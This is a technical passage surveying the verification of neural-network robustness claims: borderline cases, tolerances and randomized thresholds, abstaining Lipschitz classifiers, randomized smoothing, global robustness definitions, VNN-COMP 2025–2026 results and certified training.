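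Researchers also disagree about what noise achieves. Henzinger and Raskin wrote *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* (2000) partly in reply to Fränzle. They conclude that the sources of undecidability are "structural, robust, and intrinsic to mixed discrete-continuous dynamics", and not a side effect of infinitely precise clocks. Asarin and Bouajjani likewise stress in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* that noise alone doesn't make reachability decidable. Bournez and Campagnolo found no consensus on what a realistic model of noise would be.

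These objections apply to systems that may run for an unlimited number of steps, not to a network that runs once. For classifiers, how often borderline claims come up matters more.

### The rarity argument

Borderline claims might be too rare to matter. *Termination of Real Linear Loops* (Neumann and Tembo, 2026) proves a result of this type for simple programs. With one variable, such a program is "while b·x > 0, replace x with a·x", and the question is whether it stops from every starting value. If a is negative, it always stops, because x changes sign. If a is positive and b isn't zero, it runs forever from some starting values. Tiny changes to a or b can change the answer only if a = 0, or if b = 0 and a is at least 0. In the (a, b) plane, these cases form a line and a half-line, which have no area.

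Neumann and Tembo prove the same for any number of variables. Their algorithm is in effect a quasi-decision procedure that receives the matrix entries only as ever better approximations. The borderline cases have Lebesgue measure zero, which generalizes having zero area. So if we draw the entries at random from a distribution with a density, the algorithm halts with probability one.

Borderline cases, on which an algorithm may never halt, need not be rare. *Decision problems for linear recurrences involving arbitrary real numbers* (2020) points out that even an algorithm that never halts can count as the best possible one, so the size of the set on which an algorithm halts must be investigated separately. Neumann (2025), in *Deciding Robust Instances of an Escape Problem for Dynamical Systems*, notes that some problems have no robust cases. He studies whether a given point ever leaves a given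 region, and proves that his algorithm halts on a dense set of cases, meaning that arbitrarily close to any case there is one on which it halts. This is weaker than halting on almost every case. For example, tiny intervals around every fraction form a dense set, yet their total length can be less than 0.001.

The class of permitted changes matters too. In one of Neumann's examples, a number starts at 1 and doubles at every step, and the question is whether it ever becomes negative. It never does, but his general algorithm runs forever on this example because the definition allows a "small" change to alter the rule completely for very large numbers. He gets the answer by first mapping the unbounded line into a bounded space.

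If a classifier's radius r is fixed and its lead changes sign wherever it reaches zero, the set of inputs with borderline claims has zero volume. A claim about x₀ is borderline only if the nearest tie is exactly r away, which puts x₀ on the surface of a ball of radius r around that tie. Inputs inside the ball are closer than r to the tie, and a rival is ahead just beyond it, so their claims are false rather than borderline. However far we zoom in on x₀, the inside of the ball fills a substantial share of the view. By Lebesgue's density theorem, a set that leaves such gaps around each of its points has zero volume. In the example with c = 0.29 and r = 0.2, only two inputs have borderline claims, at about 0.2253 and 0.8503.

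The assumption about changes of sign is essential. If c is exactly at its borderline value, N touches zero at x ≈ 0.531 without crossing it, and every input within 0.2 of that point gives a borderline claim, which is 40% of the range from 0 to 1. In ReLU networks, the lead can also be zero over a whole region, as with ReLU(x − 1), which is zero for every x up to 1. Networks with such ties may be rare, but one that has them can give borderline claims for a large share of its inputs.

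Rarity results all count inputs or weight them by a probability distribution that doesn't depend on the verifier. At c = 0.29, about one in 45,000 inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a margin within a millionth of zero, but an adversary can submit such an input every time. Fränzle and colleagues also suggest, in an ambiguously worded remark about one family of tools, that failure to terminate is rare in practice. But that experience comes from engineering models, which nobody designed to keep a verifier from terminating.

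### Time limits, tolerances and partial answers

The simplest remedy is to stop the check after a fixed time and withhold the label. This preserves soundness and caps the time spent on each submission. However, an adversary can still send many submissions, each of which takes far more work to check than to produce. A limit measured in seconds also makes the result depend on how busy the computer is.

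A tolerance on the margin avoids this dependence. In the example, the gap between the bounds on N over a piece is always at most three times the width of the piece. With 2,048 pieces across a range of 0.4, the bounds on each piece are less than 0.0006 apart. Either every lower bound is positive and the check certifies the claim, or N is below 0.001 throughout some piece. This holds for every x₀, so an adversary cannot prolong the check by choosing the input. However, some true claims with margins below 0.001 may fail, which affects at most about 1% of the inputs between 0 and 1.

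As Neumann explains, a program that works from approximations to real numbers can compute only continuous functions. An exact verdict on radius 0.2 jumps from "true" to "false" as x₀ passes 0.2253, so no such program can always stop with the correct verdict. The tolerance removes this obstacle by allowing either answer near the jump.

Treating the input as uncertain doesn't remove the problem. *Decision problems for linear recurrences involving arbitrary real numbers* describes procedures that take a whole box of possible inputs and can also answer "mixed" if the box contains both robustly true and robustly false cases. Given all inputs within 0.0001 of 0.2253, such a procedure would stop and answer "mixed". But it may run forever on a box that touches the borderline point only at its edge, so the adversary could cause the same problem by shifting the input by 0.0001.

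A verifier could also drop the fixed radius and report the largest radius p it has proved so far and the smallest radius q at which it has found a counterexample. It tests two radii in parallel, one third and two thirds of the way from p to q. At most one of them can equal the critical radius, so at least one test finishes, and the gap shrinks by at least a third. Starting from 0 and 0.4, the verifier locates the critical radius to within a millionth in at most 32 rounds. If it tested only the midpoint, it would get stuck on the adversary's input, because the first midpoint, 0.2, is the one radius whose test never finishes.

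The adversary then has no special input to aim for. As long as the label stays the same, moving x₀ by some distance changes the critical radius by at most that distance, so 0.2253 gets almost the same report as its neighbours. The two reported radii fail to converge to the same value only if the lead touches zero without crossing it. With c at its borderline value and x₀ = 0.2, the proved radius would approach 0.331 without passing it, and the verifier would never find a counterexample. An adversary who controls only the input can't create such a tie, because it depends on the network.

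The user must still decide whether the reported radius is large enough. Someone who requires exactly 0.2 and has a proof for 0.199999 must either accept the slightly smaller radius or keep waiting.

### Randomness drawn after the adversary's choice

The rarity argument fails against an adversary because the adversary chooses last. If the system adds random noise after receiving the input, the adversary no longer does. When the adversary has to act through a camera or another sensor, physical noise may already provide some of this randomness, as in Fränzle's argument. When the adversary submits a file, the system has to add the noise itself.

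Numerical analysts use condition numbers to measure how strongly small errors in a problem's data can affect its solution. *On local analysis* (2019) credits Eckart and Young with showing in 1936 that the condition number of a square matrix equals the matrix's size divided by its distance from the nearest matrix without an inverse. Demmel later found that many other condition numbers are roughly one divided by the distance to the nearest "ill-posed" input. By analogy, we can define the condition number of a robustness claim as one divided by the distance from x₀ to the nearest borderline input. With radius 0.2, it is about 40 at x₀ = 0.2 and about 64,000 at x₀ = 0.2253. Near the tie, the number of equal pieces needed to settle a claim grows in proportion to this condition number.

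Spielman and Teng introduced smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is usually fast, although it is very slow on some specially constructed problems. An adversary picks the data, random noise changes them slightly, and the analysis measures the expected difficulty after the change. *A Numerical Algorithm for Zero Counting. II* (2009) describes this as replacing random data with random perturbations of given data. For condition numbers, *Robust Smoothed Analysis of a Condition Number for Linear Programming* (2008) reduces the problem to finding what fraction of the volume of a ball around the adversary's data lies within ε of an ill-posed input. The analysis is close to worst-case when the ball is tiny and becomes average-case when the ball covers the whole space.

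Suppose the system in the example adds a number drawn uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01 to x₀. The new input then lies within ε of a borderline one with probability at most ε/0.01, whatever the adversary submitted. If ε is one millionth, that probability is at most one in 10,000. A check limited to a million equal pieces would leave the claim unsettled for fewer than one in 2,500 submissions.

The noise weakens the guarantee, because a certificate with radius 0.2 around the shifted input covers only a radius of 0.19 around the original one, which may be 0.01 away. The check stops with probability one, but it still needs a time limit. With equal pieces, the amount of computation is proportional to one over the distance from the tie, and its average under uniform noise is infinite. If the verifier splits only undecided pieces, the amount of computation in this example grows with the logarithm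 of the condition number, and its average is finite.

For problems with many variables, *The probability that a small perturbation of a numerical analysis problem is difficult* proves bounds that depend only on the dimension and on the degree of the polynomials that describe the set of ill-posed inputs. *On local analysis* extends these bounds to Gaussian noise, and *Adversarial Smoothed Analysis* (2009) extends them to other noise that treats all directions alike. These bounds don't carry over directly to classifiers. The borderline inputs of a tanh network generally don't satisfy a polynomial equation, and those of a ReLU network can lie on so many flat pieces that the degree is enormous.

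The system can avoid this difficulty by keeping x₀ fixed and drawing the radius uniformly between 0.19 and 0.21. The claim is then borderline only if the radius drawn equals the critical radius of x₀. The critical radius is a single number however many variables the network has, so the chance of drawing a radius within ε of it is again at most ε/0.01. As before, we assume that the lead changes sign wherever it reaches zero.

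A random threshold for the lead works even without that assumption. The system draws a small positive number τ at random and certifies the input only if A leads by more than τ throughout the ball. For a given input and radius, the smallest lead h is fixed, so τ equals it with probability zero, whether the lead crosses zero, touches it or stays at zero over a whole region. A lead above τ is also above zero, so the random draw can't make the verifier unsound. The only drawback is that some true claims with small margins get no certificate.

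These schemes work only if the adversary can't predict the draw. An adversary who can resubmit the same input gets a new draw each time and will occasionally cause a slow check. Repeated attempts also make a certificate with an unusually large radius more likely. That certificate is valid, but a user who needs the same guarantee for every input can count only on the smallest radius in the range, 0.19.

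Randomness also doesn't help with claims that are hard to settle for other reasons. In the networks built from Wurm's logical puzzles, the margin is either −½ or at least ½, so small changes to the radius or the threshold don't make a claim easier to settle. In a large network, an adversary who wants a check to time out may therefore do better by looking for inputs where the verifier's bounds are loose than by looking for exact ties.

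## Working designs: classifiers that withhold a label near a decision boundary

An attacker who supplies the reference input can always find one at which the robustness claim is false. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that every classifier with at least two labels on real-valued inputs has such an input, however small the radius ε. A straight line from a "dog" input to a "wolf" input can be divided into steps no longer than ε, and the label must change during at least one step. The two endpoints of that step are within ε of each other but have different labels, so the classifier is not input-robust at either.

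Izza and Marques-Silva give the example of a classifier that a standard tool learned from five numbers, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1 in the other. Its label changes at about 0.6946. The classifier is input-robust at 0.7 for any radius below 0.0054, but no radius makes it input-robust at 0.6946. They conclude that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile", which goes too far. A certificate for the input 0.7 with radius 0.005 is still true, because it does not cover 0.6946. Their proof shows only that certifying a sample of inputs does not establish robustness for all inputs.

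The claim that a network is input-robust everywhere is robustly false. If the scores change slightly, the dog input and the wolf input at the two ends of the walk keep their labels, so the label must still change somewhere along the walk. A quasi-decision procedure would therefore return "false" for this claim. A designer who wants a guarantee that covers every input has to change the claim so that it exempts some inputs.

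### An extra output for "no label"

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the exemption into the network. Their design works as follows.

1. For each class i, find a number Kᵢ such that the class's score never changes by more than Kᵢ times the distance between two inputs. This is an upper bound on the score's Lipschitz constant.
2. Run the network on the input. Let yᵢ be the score of class i, and j the class with the highest score.
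3. Compute one more score, y⊥, which is the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε over all rivals i.
4. Return the label j if yⱼ is greater than y⊥. Otherwise return ⊥, which stands for "no label".

Within a distance ε, a rival's score can rise by at most Kᵢ·ε and the winner's can fall by at most Kⱼ·ε. The extra score is the rival's score plus both amounts. Suppose a photograph scores 4.1 for "dog" and 3.6 for "wolf", and neither score can change by more than 2 per unit of distance. With ε = 0.1, the extra score is 3.6 + 4 × 0.1 = 4.0, which is below 4.1, so the network returns "dog". In the worst case, "dog" falls to 3.9 and "wolf" rises to 3.8. With ε = 0.15, the extra score is 4.2, so the network withholds the label. It can certify "dog" only for radii below (4.1 − 3.6)/4 = 0.125.

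Leino and colleagues show (Theorem 1) that if the new network returns a label for an input, the original network gives the same label and is input-robust there with radius ε.

By Theorem 2, a network that checks a radius of only ε/2 still never gives different labels to two inputs within ε of each other, though it may withhold one or both labels. Half the radius is enough because each labeled input has its own certificate, and the midpoint between the two inputs is at most ε/2 from both. If one input were labeled "dog" and the other "wolf", the original network would have to give the midpoint both labels, which is impossible.

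This covers the attacker who alters a certified photograph and submits the result. If the system labels the original "dog" with the full radius ε, every version within ε gets "dog" or no label. An attacker may only want the system to withhold a label, and experiments have tested such attacks. The full radius also helps with photographs that get no label to begin with. Suppose the original network outputs "dog" by a small margin on such a photograph. With a check of radius ε/2, a change of size ε might produce an input that the system labels "wolf". With the full radius this can't happen, because the system labels an input "wolf" only if the original network outputs "wolf" everywhere within ε of it.

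Neither theorem limits what happens after a larger change. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an adversarial example can itself be certified if the attacker moves it far enough past the boundary. A certificate therefore can't show that nobody has tampered with the input. In their extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same label is certified at every input.

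### What loose bounds cost

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes in its review of ten years of such designs that no classifier with two or more labels is itself Lipschitz, because its output jumps from one label to another. The Lipschitz condition applies instead to the network's scores. It is easy to meet, since every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has some finite Lipschitz constant, but finding that constant and getting useful radii from it is difficult.

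Leino and colleagues bound how much the whole network can stretch a distance by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch one. Computing this bound takes some time after training, but certifying inputs then takes almost no extra computation. Their network certified the whole test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, in 0.4 seconds. But the bound can be far too large, because the inputs that one layer stretches most are often not those that the next layer stretches most.

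The two-neuron network N(x) = 0.29 − tanh(2x) + tanh(x) shows the effect. Its lead changes by at most 1 per unit of x, so the exact constant is 1, but the layer-by-layer product is √5 × √2, or about 3.16. At x = 0.2 the lead is 0.107, so the method can certify a radius of about 0.107 with the exact constant and 0.034 with the product. The critical radius is 0.225. For ε = 0.05, the table shows how many inputs between 0 and 1 would get no label.

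| Method | Inputs without a label |
|---|---|
| Exact verifier | 20% |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | 58% |
| Layer-by-layer product | 86% |

The 20% are inputs within 0.05 of a tie, where the claim is false or borderline. All other refusals concern robustly true claims.

Training reduces this loss because "no label" never counts as a correct answer during training, so the network learns to avoid unnecessary steepness. On CIFAR-10, the bound on the trained network's slope was 15.8. The steepest slope Leino and colleagues could find anywhere was 11.0, and the average near the test images was 3.7. They also prove that, for any finite set of inputs that local bounds can certify, some network exists whose global bound certifies the same inputs, but they don't prove that training will find it.

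Nobody knows exactly how many robust claims a network like this withholds, but two measurements bound the number. *LiST* (2026) puts the true share of inputs that are both correctly labelled and robust between the certified share and the share that survives an attack, because an attack may miss counterexamples. The 2021 results of Leino and colleagues can be split this way. All figures are percentages of the test images, and MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

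| Test set and radius | Correct label | Correct and certified | Attack found a counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0 | 62.8 | 15.1 | 19.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0 | 58.4 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5 | 22.4 | 3.2 | 9.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the network withheld the label for 18.6% of the test images even though its top class was correct. Withholding was right for at least 7.8% of the test images, but the other 10.8% may include many robust claims. If the provable bound on the constant had been as low as the steepest slope found, the certified share would have risen from 58% to 64%. Looseness of the bound could therefore explain about half of the 10.8%, while exact ties hardly matter at this scale.

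Later designs fix the constant at 1 by construction. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep the weight matrices orthogonal. Orthogonal matrices preserve distances, so multiplying the layers' factors no longer inflates the bound. They trained networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and report certified accuracy up to 8% higher than earlier Lipschitz designs at radius 1.

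A classifier can also withhold less often by returning more than one label. In *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021), a network that can't certify its top class may certify a small set of classes instead. Suppose that "cat" scores 0.2 for the photograph above and also has a constant of 2. With ε = 0.15, the network can't separate "dog" from "wolf", but "cat" can't overtake either, since 0.2 + 0.6 is far below 3.6. The answer "dog or wolf" therefore holds throughout the ball.

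Like a quasi-decision procedure, these networks never certify a false claim, assuming the certifier's code and arithmetic are correct. But they compute one bound and don't refine it. They therefore always finish, even on a tie, but give no answer on many robust claims. Leino and colleagues suggest falling back on a slower verifier for inputs that the fast check can't certify. Theorem 2 would still hold, since its proof needs only that every returned label has a valid certificate.

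### Randomized smoothing

Some networks are too large or too irregular for a useful Lipschitz bound. Randomized smoothing avoids the need for one by replacing the classifier with an average. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed label of an input as the class that the original network returns most often when given the input plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate.

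Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed label stays the same for every change of Euclidean length less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The proof looks for the worst network that fits the known probabilities. With two classes, this is a network whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the input by a distance d towards that surface lowers the probability of class A from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

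The formula is closely related to the rule of Leino and colleagues. Later work, which Cohen and colleagues cite, shows that Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability, treated as that class's score, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Dividing the lead by the sum of the two classes' constants, 2/σ, gives R. Smoothing thus supplies a known constant for any network.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so the system has to estimate them. The usual procedure draws 100,000 noisy copies and computes a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most 0.001. It then uses one minus this bound as an upper bound on p_B, which reduces the formula to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), with the lower bound used for p_A. If σ = 0.5 and the network labels 90,000 copies "dog", the lower bound is about 0.897 and the certified radius is about 0.63. If it labels only 50,400 copies "dog", the lower bound falls just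 below one half and the system withholds the label.

Smoothing also fails to certify some robust claims. Suppose "dog" has probability 0.45 and eleven other classes have 0.05 each. The full formula gives a radius of 0.38 for σ = 0.5, but the shortcut assigns all the remaining probability, 0.55, to the runner-up and so gives no certificate. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

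In 2019, Cohen and colleagues obtained the following results on ImageNet, where no other certified method worked at the time. They chose σ separately for each radius.

| Radius | Correct label | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 44% | 12% |

A change of length 1 could alter 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels each, out of 255. On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues found that smoothing certified 64.2% of the test images, while their own network certified 58.4%. But smoothing took more than ten hours, compared with 0.4 seconds for their network, and each of its certificates had a small chance of being wrong.

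### Why sampling never settles a tie

If two classes each have probability one half, no number of samples can establish that they are tied. Any finite series of results from a tied input could also come from an input where one class has probability 0.5000001. More samples only narrow the range of plausible probabilities. It takes roughly 2.4 million samples to distinguish 0.501 from one half with the usual error rate, and a hundred times as many to distinguish 0.5001.

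Certifying a radius r also requires p_A to exceed a threshold, Φ(r/σ), which is about 0.841 when r and σ are both 0.5. An input whose p_A equals this threshold is borderline for the sampling test, even though "dog" is far more probable than any other label.

A fixed number of samples suits few inputs. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that when the test draws 100,000 samples, the first ten may already show that an input can't get a certificate, so the rest are wasted. For another input, 100,000 may be too few, but drawing more and testing again would exceed the permitted error. Voráček therefore uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at most an α chance that any of them misses the true probability. One construction updates the interval only at 2, 4, 8 and so on samples, and allows an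 error probability of α/(k(k + 1)) at 2ᵏ samples. These allowances add up to at most α however long the test runs.

The system can now sample until the interval lies entirely above or entirely below the required probability. If p_A differs from the required probability, sampling stops with probability one. If they are equal, it runs forever with probability at least 1 − α. Apart from the small chance of error, this is a quasi-decision procedure for whether p_A exceeds the required probability. Like interval-halving, it is vulnerable to an adversary who chooses inputs near the threshold, because an input ten times closer takes about a hundred times as many samples.

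### Exempting inputs with low confidence

A developer can try to prove a guarantee for the whole input space before deployment, rather than check each input as it arrives. Because of the impossibility result, such a guarantee has to exclude inputs near the decision boundary. Three recent definitions use the network's confidence to identify these inputs.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, measure confidence by how far the top score leads the next. A network is δ-globally robust for a class if no permitted change can alter the label of any input on which that class leads by at least δ. Their tool, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest δ for which this holds. It keeps a lower limit, below which it has found a violation, and an upper limit, above which it has a proof, and it can report both at any time. As in the search for the critical radius,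 it can't get stuck on a single borderline value. With a three-hour timeout, the average gap between the limits was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, an existing verifier. For one network that reads handwritten digits, the two limits met, giving the exact lead above which blacking out a square of nine pixels can't turn a 2 into a 3.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use the softmax function instead, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The confidence is the largest of these numbers, about 61% for scores of 4.1, 3.6 and 0.2. Their definition requires that if an input has confidence above a threshold τ, every input within ε of it has the same label. They verified this property by joining two copies of a network, and tested four networks with at most 50 neurons each. For three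 of them, they proved the property for confidence above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less per query. For the fourth, which rates credit risks, they proved it for confidence above 0.75.

A classifier fails the definition if a small change to an input can turn a confident "dog" into a low-confidence "wolf". In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (June 2026), Athavale, Teuber and colleagues consider this too strict for systems that send low-confidence answers to a person. Their symmetric version forbids different labels for two nearby inputs only if the classifier's confidence is above τ for both.

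The two versions correspond to the theorems of Leino and colleagues. For a system that withholds every label with confidence of τ or less, the asymmetric version means that the original network is input-robust with radius ε wherever the system answers, as in Theorem 1. The symmetric version means that the system never gives two nearby inputs different answers, as in Theorem 2. The midpoint argument also applies, so an asymmetric proof for ε gives a symmetric one for 2ε.

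The 2026 paper's tool, TwoSafe, follows both copies of the network together and bounds the difference between them directly. The table gives the lowest tested threshold that TwoSafe could prove within a two-hour limit.

| Task | ReLU units | Inputs | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 7 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2.0 s) |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
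| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| Recognising human activity | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| Recognising human activity | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

The 2024 method ran out of memory on the activity network and produced only timeouts or false alarms on the particle and aircraft networks. These networks are small, and the aircraft result covers only part of the input range. In the last row, TwoSafe found a real violation of the symmetric version at τ = 0.6, which also refutes the asymmetric version at that threshold. It reached no answer for either version at 0.7 or 0.8.

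We also learn little from a proved threshold until we know how many real inputs exceed it. Like the tolerance of a δ-complete procedure, the threshold depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the confidence in the example from 61% to 99%. Dividing them by a large enough number puts the confidence for every input below the threshold, and the property then holds because it no longer applies to any input. A lead of δ has the same problem. The rule of Leino and colleagues doesn't, because the Lipschitz constants scale with the scores.

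TwoSafe's search resembles the interval-halving procedure of Franek and colleagues, with a time limit added. But with more than two classes, smaller regions don't always help. To keep its calculations linear, the tool replaces "confidence above τ" with a minimum lead over each rival class. For τ = 0.6, this minimum is 0.405. Scores of 0.5, 0 and 0 meet this condition, although the confidence is only 45%. If two nearby inputs have such scores but different top classes, the tool can neither exclude the pair nor confirm it as a violation, however finely it splits the regions. It then runs until the time limit, even if the claim is robustly true.

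## Benchmarks: how many robustness questions get an answer

VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers give all the tools the same questions and, since 2021, have run them on standardised hardware. Each question consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* covers 13 tools and 3,373 questions from 24 regular benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 claims (59%) and refuted 1,182 (35%). It failed on the other 209 (6%), including one that it answered wrongly. It also won in 2025, when it proved 1,493 claims and refuted 1,082 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). That year had only 16 regular benchmarks, so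 the totals aren't comparable.

The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions. Its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, settled 1,551. It looks for a counterexample and then computes bounds without splitting the problem.

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on eight of the benchmarks. The other 16 account for the remaining 19 failures.

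| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
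| Digits and small photographs (CORA) | 0.6–1.1 million | 30 s on average | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Networks from certified training | not listed | 6 min on average | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The overall success rate of 94% depends on which questions the organisers include. Almost a third of the questions come from safeNLP, where α,β-CROWN answered all of them, and without these the rate is 91%. The designers of some image benchmarks also removed claims that a quick method could prove, which makes the remaining ones harder than average.

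The preparation of the certified-training benchmark gives a better estimate for ordinary use. Its designer ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per claim. The verifier timed out on 5% of the 60,000 claims. These networks had special training that makes them easier to verify, so the share would probably be higher for ordinary networks.

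The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG-16 network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every claim about it, though some of these claims let only a single pixel change. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer claims. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the false claims from this set, so a buggy tool that answered "proved" too often could have got the same result.

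### Counterexamples within a tolerance

A tool that refutes a claim must supply an input that violates it, and the organisers rerun the network on that input. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues noticed that rounding could make the same input produce slightly different outputs on different hardware. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The tolerance raised the number of wrong answers from 62 to 495, because each newly accepted counterexample made any "proved" answer to the same question wrong. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and can't prove that no counterexample exists. But NNV, which computes bounds, also went from no wrong answers to 19.

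The 2026 organisers pointed out that a tolerance on the input condition slightly enlarges the ball, and a claim that is true for the original ball may be false for the larger one. One tool could then correctly prove the claim while another correctly refuted it. The new rules require the input to lie exactly within the permitted region and allow a tolerance only on the output.

| Result of the rerun | Score for the refutation | Effect on a tool that answered "proved" |
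|---|---|---|
| The output violates the claim | full points | penalty |
| The output is within 10⁻⁴ of a violation | full points | none |
| Neither, or the input isn't permitted | penalty | none |

The middle row is close to a "δ-satisfiable" answer with δ = 10⁻⁴. For a robustness claim, both results show only that some rival's score comes within δ of the label's score. If the margin h is positive but no larger than δ, the competition accepts a proof from one tool and a refutation from another, as a δ-complete procedure may return either answer. How much 10⁻⁴ matters depends on the scale of the scores, as it does for δ. But the competition's rule distinguishes a real violation from a near miss, which a "δ-satisfiable" answer does not.

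At least one question in 2026 seems to have been this close to the boundary. In a 50-question benchmark about adaptive cruise control, outside the regular track, α,β-CROWN proved 34 claims and another verifier, PyRAT, refuted 17. Neither received a penalty. These add up to 51, so PyRAT must have refuted at least one claim that α,β-CROWN proved, which the rules allow only if the counterexample is within the tolerance. The totals for the 24 regular benchmarks don't imply any such overlap.

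### Ties or cost?

We don't know the margins of the 208 questions that α,β-CROWN left unanswered, but we can compare cases with the same margin and different difficulty.

The ACAS Xu questions concern 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The first attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now answer all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds. The networks and claims haven't changed, so neither have their margins, and the improvement must come from better algorithms and hardware.

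Tools also differ in how many of the same questions they settle. On CIFAR-100, a verifier called NeuralSAT left 63 of the 200 questions open, while α,β-CROWN left 40. α,β-CROWN therefore settled at least 23 of the questions that NeuralSAT left open, each within 100 seconds.

The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark deliberately makes networks harder to verify without changing the functions they compute. To see how this can work, suppose a unit's input z stays between 1 and 3 throughout the ball. The unit is always on, so a verifier can treat it as linear. But z also equals 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), and both of these new units switch at z = 2. The verifier now has to bound them loosely or consider the two cases separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of such units, even though the margin hasn't changed.

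Conversely, a borderline question can be easy. The SAT ReLU benchmark, which the competition uses to catch wrong answers, turns logical puzzles into networks. A counterexample must make the second output at most zero, but that output is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. At a solution it is therefore exactly zero, and raising it even slightly would remove every counterexample. The 50 questions with a solution are all borderline, so the procedure of Franek and colleagues would run forever on them. Several tools still solved all 50, because they only had to find one suitable input and evaluate the network there.

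Small margins do make verification slower, though. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) searched for the critical radius of each image, starting with 20 values between 0.001 and 0.4. It then moved in steps of 0.002 from both sides toward the point where the verdict changes, until a query reached the one-hour limit. Many queries timed out, particularly near that point. The search was designed to test this region, so we can't infer from it how often such cases come up in ordinary use. A fixed grid will almost never hit the critical radius exactly, so most of these timeouts are on claims that have a robust answer but a small margin.

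A small margin is only one of several causes of difficulty. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) measures it and four others: how much of the margin is lost when using interval bounds, the share of units that can switch within the ball, the number of linear pieces needed to approximate the lead within the ball, and the number of input directions that affect the lead.

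The theorems about borderline formulas thus explain little of why verifiers leave questions unanswered. They show that a procedure may fail when h is exactly zero, but verifiers mostly seem to fail because their bounds are loose and they have many cases to check, as we would expect for an NP-complete problem.

### Training networks to have provable margins

When a verifier can't prove that a network is robust, one option is to change the network. Certified training adjusts the weights so that the verifier can prove a positive margin for as many training inputs as possible.

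Suppose a photograph scores 4.1 for "dog" and 3.6 for "wolf", but interval bounds show only that "dog" scores at least 3.0 and "wolf" at most 3.4 within the ball. Certified training calculates the error from 3.0 and 3.4, which puts "wolf" ahead, instead of from the photograph's actual scores as ordinary training does. It then changes the weights to raise the lower bound for "dog" and reduce the upper bound for "wolf". This can increase the margin itself, tighten the bounds, or both.

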